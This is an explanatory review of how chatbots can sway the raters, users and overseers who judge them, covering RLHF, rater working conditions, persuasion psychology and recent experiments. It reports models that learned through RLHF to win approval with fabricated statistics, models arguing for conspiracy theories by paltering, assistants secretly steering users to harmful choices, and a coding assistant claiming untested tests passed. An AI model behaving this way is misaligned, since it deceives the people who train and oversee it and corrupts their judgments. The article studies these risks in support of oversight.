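# How conversational AI can persuade the people who rate and oversee it

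## What does it mean for an AI to persuade the people who judge it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions. Predicting text well does not make a model reliable or safe, so developers ask people to judge what it writes and use the judgments to train it further and to check it. People can misjudge answers, and it is easy to do so when a wrong answer is well defended. Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or decision through communication, whether or not the reasons are good. An AI persuades its judges when the way it argues, words or presents an answer changes their verdict.

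*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater in the study who had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. The question was about the effect of redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. A language model generated an argument for the wrong answer, that publishers would gain money. The argument included what looked like quotations about economic studies, with named researchers, dates and gains in the billions of dollars. The model had fabricated the statistics, but the rater approved: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

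This rater was short of time rather than lazy. The study paid $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, most of its recruits described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and on average they used the full three minutes. But the passages were about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words) long, which would take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes. Nobody could have read the whole passage and checked the figures against it in three minutes.

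### Who judges, and what the judgment decides

A rater is a person paid or asked to score, compare or label a model's outputs, and these judgments become training data. Most paid raters work for contracting firms. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (2026) for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google has as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who do such work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

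Ordinary users also judge AI when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or when they visit Chatbot Arena, a public site that shows two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Developers use these votes to compare and advertise models, and sometimes to train them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes user feedback as an input to the next round of training. Unlike paid raters, users often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to grade the response.

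Safety testers look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and their findings help developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic says its crowd workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. If a model uses a plausible explanation to persuade a tester to dismiss a real problem, the developer may release the model without fixing that problem.

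An overseer is a person who decides whether to accept, correct or stop what an AI does. Raters are overseers, and so are a programmer who approves an AI's change to a payment system and a lawyer who signs a brief that a model drafted. The programmer's and lawyer's judgments usually aren't used to train a model. Each decides a single case, and a mistake harms a client or customer.

### From a judgment to a trained model

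Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, and the feedback stage followed.

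1. The developer chose a prompt, usually one that a customer had typed.
2. The model wrote several candidate answers to it.
3. A contractor ranked the answers from best to worst. (In other set-ups the rater picks one of two, or gives each answer a score.)
4. The developer trained a second model, the reward model, on these rankings to predict which output people would prefer. A reward model turns any answer into a number.
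5. The first model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this, chosen partly by a screening test. They ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The last step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. Developers can repeat the cycle by having raters compare the improved model's answers.

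Human judgment therefore enters at the third step, and the later steps use a learned approximation of it. If raters prefer answers that contain numbers, the reward model can learn to score any such answer higher, whether or not the numbers are accurate. For this reason, Wen and colleagues distinguish between what is correct, what hurried people approve and what the reward model predicts they will approve. Training raises predicted approval, and it improves correctness only to the extent that predicted approval tracks correctness.

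### How rating works now

The basic task has changed little since InstructGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT replies. OpenAI has them train the chatbot to be less sycophantic. The instructions call for accurate help and a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Both are sensible goals, but raters assess them together, and a rater who is unsure of the facts can still be quite sure about the style.

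Raters often have little time to check an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checking single sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy completed about one every two minutes and twenty seconds. According to OSnews, documents that Bloomberg saw during Google's early race with OpenAI showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, and the subjects included medication doses and state law. In the survey of 160 American data workers behind the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The sample is small and a union has an interest in such findings, but the complaint about time agrees with the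 other two accounts.

Developers have also handed much of the rating to AI. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents of six model families from five companies, describes a growing reliance on model-generated data in place of human labels. Cost is one reason and accuracy can be another. In the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, an AI rater with a search engine judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average individual and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. People still did better on the sentences the AI rater was least confident about, judging 71.3% correctly compared with the AI rater's 60.5%.

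Systems that use AI raters still depend on human judgment, but at an earlier stage. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a marking scheme for each question, and rewards schemes that rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. An AI judge also scores the scheme's quality, but only the ranking test is based directly on human comparisons. *EnGRICH* (2026) takes criteria from critiques that people wrote and extends them to data that records only which answer won, so a few human opinions shape many scores. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as any gap between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and people's own. By that definition, an AI rater that reproduces people's tendency to be swayed by invented statistics is unbiased.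 *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reduces the need for human labels, but warns that its method may amplify the biases of both annotators and judges.

Human and AI ratings are also hard to separate in practice. Cox found that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for breaking the rules by using AI to do their rating. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Outsiders cannot tell how common any of this is. Chalkidis found little in developers' documents about how they select and train raters, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), drawing on that work, dates this lack of disclosure to after 2022. Much of what the public knows about current rating comes from leaks and from the workers themselves.

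### Persuasion and its neighbours

Some writers define persuasion more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits it to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction works well for a voter with an evening to think. But a rater with three minutes often cannot inspect the reasons and is swayed anyway, so the wider definition suits rating better. Under that definition, manipulation is the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

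An assistant persuades without manipulating when it points the rater to the paragraph of the passage that settles the question. A coding assistant deceives when it reports that tests passed but never ran them, and so does an assistant that invents statistics about open-access journals. But an assistant can manipulate without saying anything false. For example, it might tell a reviewer that a competent engineer would have approved the change by now, which exploits the reviewer's embarrassment and gives no information about the code.

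Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. For example, a user says they are sure their flawed business plan is sound, and the model praises it. The praise may not change what the user believes, since it wins approval by leaving their mistaken belief in place.

Over-reliance means following an AI's wrong judgment and doing worse as a result than one would have done alone. This can happen without the AI making any argument. For example, a fact-checker over-relies on the label "Accurate" if they copy it for a sentence whose error they would have caught on their own. Jain and colleagues observed over-reliance when they showed raters the AI's explanation, confidence and labels.

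A false approval occurs when a rater accepts a wrong output, whatever the reason. Suppose a reviewer working alone would approve about 30 of 100 faulty answers, and approves 45 when also shown the model's arguments. All 45 are false approvals, but the arguments account for only about 15 of them.

The opposite error is under-reliance, failing to use an AI's judgment when it is right. A reviewer who comes to distrust every fluent answer will approve less bad work but also reject more good work. In the DeepMind study, a person who ignored the fact-checking AI would have been, on average, more than twelve percentage points less accurate. Anyone who proposes a way to reduce persuasion has to count both kinds of error.

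A rater may not have held a belief for an AI to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue from decades of behavioural research that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues surround the question. In two sets of rating data, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, and excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument applies chiefly to judgments of value, which have no answer key. For these, a persuasive answer may supply the rater's opinion.

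### One judgment, or a trained model

Whether an answer shifts a person's judgment is a separate question from whether training on many judgments makes a model more persuasive. A confident draft can mislead a lawyer even if no developer ever trains on the lawyer's decision. Raters' slight preference for confident wording might change only one judgment in fifty, too few for any rater to notice, but a reward model could still learn that preference from tens of thousands of rankings.

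Evidence that an answer sways raters doesn't show that training teaches the model to persuade them, or vice versa. Raters may fall for a trick that the reward model fails to pick up, or the developer may train against it, as OpenAI does when it has raters mark down sycophancy. The two questions therefore need different evidence. To learn whether an answer sways people, a researcher can show different versions of it to randomly chosen groups and compare their verdicts. To learn what training does, the researcher needs the same model before and after training, and raters who do not know which one they are reading, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

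Neither kind of persuasion requires the model to intend it. Nobody in that experiment told the model to mislead, but training made high-scoring answers more likely, including wrong answers that scored well.

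## What did research on human persuaders find about sources, warnings and arguments?

Psychologists studied persuasion for decades before people began rating chatbots' answers, and researchers use their theories and experimental designs to test AI persuasion. Experimenters usually give groups of people versions of a message that differ in one detail, such as the author's name, and compare how much each group's opinions change. Most of the messages concern matters of opinion, so the results show what changes people's views but not whether the change makes those views more accurate.

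### Who the message comes from

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on current disputes. One was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some copies credited it at the end to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. In an earlier survey, 94% of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

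The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. When the source was credible, students moved towards the article's position in more cases than they moved away from it, a difference of 23.0 percentage points. When the source was not credible, the difference was 6.6 points. The gap between credible and non-credible sources was widest for the article on submarines. For an article on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

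Students learned about as much from both kinds of source, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly. But the source named at the end of an article affected how they judged its reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% considered its conclusion justified by the facts when the source was credible, compared with 51% when it was not. If raters behave the same way, their scores for an answer's reasoning will partly depend on who they think wrote the answer.

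Four weeks later, the credible sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with the discredited sources had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. Psychologists call this kind of delayed rise the sleeper effect, and they have long disputed it. The rise here amounted to about nine net changes of mind in 122 cases, and the reported significance test compares the two trends but doesn't test the rise alone.

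*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a later meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín that pools the results of many studies, suggests that the effect is real but conditional. It appeared when both the arguments and the reason to distrust the source made a strong first impression. It was larger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message. It was also larger when people learned about the source only after reading, as in Hovland and Weiss's study, which printed the name at the end.

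### When people weigh the arguments

In their elaboration likelihood model, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people form an opinion by one of two routes. On the central route, they think through the arguments. On the peripheral route, they go by a cue instead, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. In this model, people take the central route when they have both the motive and the ability to think the arguments through. A personal stake provides a motive, and distraction reduces ability.

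The classic test is by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality. Every student heard the same speaker argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The experimenters varied three things:

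- **Personal relevance.** The exam would begin either the following year or in ten years, long after these students had left.
- **Source expertise.** The recording drew on a report either by a national commission under a Princeton professor or by a class at a local high school.
- **Argument strength.** The speaker gave eight arguments. The strong ones cited statistics and other data, and the weak ones relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

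The table gives the students' average support for the exam on a standardised scale. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to take the exam were swayed by the strength of the arguments, and the source made almost no difference. For students whom the exam would never affect, the source mattered about twice as much as the arguments. In that group, weak arguments from the commission were more persuasive than strong arguments from the school class, although the difference could be due to chance.

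The experimenters called an argument strong if it had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, whether or not it was true. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities, which students in a listening booth could not check. Careful thought therefore protects people against an empty appeal to authority, but much less against false evidence. The rater who approved the invented figures about open-access journals in the experiment by Wen and colleagues may have been thinking hard about the argument.

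Arguments also affected how expert the speaker seemed. On an 11-point scale, students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. Changing the stated source made a smaller difference, 6.8 compared with 5.7. So an answer full of figures may seem authoritative without any label or claim of expertise.

In an earlier experiment by Chaiken (1980), students with a stake in the topic changed their views more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. The speaker's likability swayed students without a stake, but the number of arguments did not. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments may itself be a cue, because a listener can notice that a list is long without evaluating the arguments. They therefore gave everyone in their own experiment eight arguments. The objection matters for chatbots because a long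 answer might persuade even an attentive reader by its length.

Later tests of the theory gave less consistent results. According to the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, the evidence that a personal stake makes people process a message without bias is "somewhat unstable". Its two experiments gave some support to a narrower claim, that a personal stake has this effect only when people have few existing ideas about the topic. Johnson and Eagly argued in a meta-analysis that researchers had used the word "involvement" for different things. The broad pattern has influenced most later work, but a personal stake doesn't reliably make people judge a message impartially.

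### Suspicion and warnings

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. A shopper who recognises flattery as a sales tactic can discount the compliment. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines this knowledge as familiarity with marketers' common tactics and assumptions about their aims. This knowledge may help less with a chatbot that has nothing obvious to sell.

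Being suspicious of a persuader also takes mental effort. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how readily those motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare.

Warning people about a persuasive message might help them resist it. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which researchers told people that a message opposing their views was coming. It measured effects in standard deviations, where psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In 17 comparisons, warned people moved 0.38 less towards the message than unwarned people did. In seven comparisons, however, warned people still ended up 0.21 closer to the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message.

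The average combines very different results for different topics. Six experiments compared topics that affected people directly with topics that did not. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 on topics that affected people directly and by 0.01 on the others. Two experiments with very large effects raise the 0.92 figure, but the direction was the same in five of the six. In three experiments, including two of those six, researchers gave some of the warned people a distracting task before the message arrived, and the warning no longer protected them.

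Wood and Quinn concluded that a warning works by prompting people to rehearse their own side of the question, which requires interest and attention. According to Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, people value the freedom to hold their own opinions and resist open attempts to change their minds in order to restore that freedom, which they can do without thinking about the topic. If this is right, warnings that mention an intent to persuade should provoke the most resistance. But Wood and Quinn found similar effects for warnings of intent alone (0.45) and warnings that gave only the topic and the position (0.42). Reactance may still play some part, because one experiment in their sample found that people warned of persuasive intent worried more about manipulation.

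Two other results from Wood and Quinn complicate the use of warnings. The effect of a warning did not vary detectably with the strength of the arguments that followed, which suggests warned people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Warned people also shifted towards the message's position before it arrived, by 0.37 on average and by 0.71 when they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn think people agreed early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message.

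### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A more specific warning, disclosure, tells people that their adviser gains from misleading them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Experiments on disclosure are especially useful because many have a correct answer, so researchers can measure whether people end up better or worse off.

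Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported that disclosure can harm the people it should protect. Cain describes the full experiment in his dissertation. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. Estimators were paid more for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimate was accurate, but others were paid more when it was too high. In one group, a note in large type disclosed this to the estimator.

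The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel that it is acceptable to give biased advice to a client who knows about the conflict of interest, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later tested both explanations.

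The jars were a flawed test because people tended to underestimate them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser stayed with the same client throughout and had to write out any disclosure by hand. Advisers recommended prices about $31,000 above their own best estimates when the conflict was hidden, and about $52,000 above them when it was disclosed. Clients discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but not enough, and earned $0.87 per house, compared with $1.37 when the conflict was hidden. Feedback on actual prices in the last two rounds did not detectably help them.

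People also discount advice too little when the advice cannot change. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the disclosures made no significant difference.

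Other researchers have tested whether disclosure also backfires under different conditions. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar design with advisers who had reputations to protect, and found that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, examined whether sanctions could offset the harm in dealings between investors and financial advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that the experimental results conflict, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

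Disclosure can also damage trust in good advice. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers disclosed a conflict of interest while giving high-quality advice. People thought worse of the adviser's character even when they had all the information they needed to judge the advice.

### Predictions for a hurried rater

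The following are predictions about a rater who has three minutes, earns a flat fee per task and cannot check the answer. None of the experiments above tested such a person.

Under the elaboration likelihood model, this rater should often rely on cues, because the rater has little stake in the answer and little ability to evaluate it. Length, a confident tone and apparent expertise should raise approval of both right and wrong answers. Petty and colleagues also list the number of people responsible for judging a message as a possible influence on effort, so a rater who knows that four others are scoring the same answer may try less hard. Paying for accuracy should increase effort, but a rater who still cannot check the facts can judge only whether the argument seems sound, so fabricated evidence should still persuade them.

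Research on source credibility predicts that a trusted name or a claimed credential will immediately raise approval, including the scores raters give for reasoning. The sleeper effect should hardly matter to someone who decides within minutes. It could matter to a lawyer who dismisses a chatbot's doubtful claim and a month later remembers the claim but not its source.

The persuasion knowledge model predicts that raters will rarely suspect an attempt to persuade them, because the task looks like grading and time pressure leaves them too little attention to be suspicious.

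The theories disagree about warnings. If reactance is the main mechanism, telling raters that an answer was written to win approval should make them resist it even when they have no time to think, and pushy wording should backfire. If Wood and Quinn are right that resistance takes thought, the same warning should have very little effect on a hurried rater with no personal interest in the topic. Under either theory, a warning that works may also lower approval of correct answers.

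Research on conflicts of interest predicts that a rater who learns of a bias, but not its size, will usually correct for it too little. Warning the rater cannot make a finished answer more exaggerated, so the harm from added exaggeration should be absent from any single judgment. But if warned raters discount every answer during training, the answers that score best may be those that exaggerate enough to overcome the discount, and the model could learn to exaggerate more.

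## How persuasive is conversational AI, and what makes it so?

Unlike the Yale articles and the Missouri recordings, a chatbot can answer objections, and researchers have now tested chatbots as persuaders in experiments with thousands of people. In most of these experiments, a participant rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. An effect of ten points means that participants ended up, on average, ten points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

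### AI against laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a human or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They weren't told which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

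The human experts had plenty of help. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, picking those they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best performers won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
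| Tournament winners | 87 top performers from a four-round contest among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the best single persuader among the laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

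Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

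The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound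 may not carry over to ordinary giving. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the stakes low.

Persuading someone to act may take different arguments from changing their opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured effects on both attitudes and behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as finding that the two effects can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information change behaviour less than they change attitudes. They therefore told the model in the donation experiment to explain what a gift would achieve.

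Most of the change in opinion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision. The small remaining effect on opinions counts against the explanation that participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

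### Facts by the dozen

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied what makes a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. They varied the models' instructions, size and training, and the information the models had about the participant.

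The instructions included eight strategies, several of them from research on political campaigning. Among them were storytelling; moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values; and deep canvassing, which asks people about their experiences before arguing with them. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

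Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect among all the experimental conditions. The correlation was stronger in the 2026 experiments, and it held for humans as well as for AI. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

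These are correlations between conditions that differed in other ways too. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. When the experimenters told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, its effect dropped sharply. Asking it for the shortest replies that would still persuade cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 but did not detectably reduce its persuasive effect. The shorter version still contained about 18 claims, compared with 26 in the longer one.

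It is less clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or listeners may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, as Petty and colleagues suspected. Hackenburg and colleagues say their 2026 data cannot separate these explanations.

Personalisation made the model only 0.4 points more persuasive on average in the 2025 experiments, and no method added more than one point. The methods included telling the model what the participant already thought and why, and training it on participants' age, gender, politics and other details. Size mattered somewhat more, as a model trained with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The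 difference lay in their post-training, the stage of training that includes RLHF.

The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small one rose from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models, already heavily post-trained, gained only about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no detectable gain.

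### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but what made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

When told to use facts and evidence, the newer version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies by predicted persuasion lowered the open models' accuracy by a further 2.2 points. With the most persuasive combination of settings, the estimated persuasive effect was 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

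This does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, and they lean towards thinking that errors are a by-product of producing so many claims. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, there is no sign in the data that people penalised the model for its errors. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect).

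### Arguing for false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied persuasion about conspiracy theories, where there is usually a correct answer, unlike in most of the policy questions above. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for it or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. In the three experiments with GPT-4o, fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false.

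| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory: belief rose by | Arguing against it: belief fell by | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, the differences between the directions are small enough to be chance. On average, arguing for the truth had no advantage, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. But arguing for the truth more often produced big changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

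The instruction to be accurate weakened the false case by roughly two-thirds and left the true one about as strong as before. Part of the drop came from the approximately 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the false theory, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. It did this largely by paltering, which means choosing and arranging true statements so that they suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker checking such an answer claim by claim may find little to object to.

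In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four of the most advanced models at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently train a capable model to resist this kind of instruction, but three of the four had not.

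The participants' opinions of the AI are especially relevant to rating. In the first experiment, they scored its arguments at 4.1 out of 5 when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 3.8 when it debunked one, and they found the promoting AI more informative and less adversarial. The second experiment gave a similar result. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the debunking AI was rated higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants therefore did not reliably prefer either the promoting or the debunking AI.

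After the first experiment, an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. This remedy works only if someone knows which conversations were misleading.

### Assistants with a hidden agenda

In the experiments described so far, the model argued openly for a position, even if participants did not know who had told it to. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave some assistants a secret goal. Their 233 participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had one with hidden instructions to steer them to a harmful option, and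 a third had one with the same instructions and a list of established psychological tactics.

In financial decisions, the steering assistant moved people to a harmful option in about 61% of cases. The figure for the neutral assistant was 28% in the paper's results but 36% in its abstract, so the gap is large but its exact size is uncertain. For emotional problems, the rates were 42% with the steering assistant and 13% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched.

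More than three-quarters of the people with a manipulative assistant still called it helpful. Some said without being asked that it seemed to have an ulterior motive, up to 29% in the group that discussed purchases with the assistant that had been given tactics. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, so the percentages would poorly predict what people do with their own savings. The experiment adds evidence that influence can change which option people pick, as well as how strongly they agree with a statement, while leaving them satisfied with the help.

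### Does it work outside the laboratory?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in elections and found very little, despite evidence that AI can outdo champion debaters. On this view, the experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" because people sign up, give the chatbot their attention and probably don't hold their opinions very firmly. Simon similarly argues that the hard part is getting people's attention in the first place.

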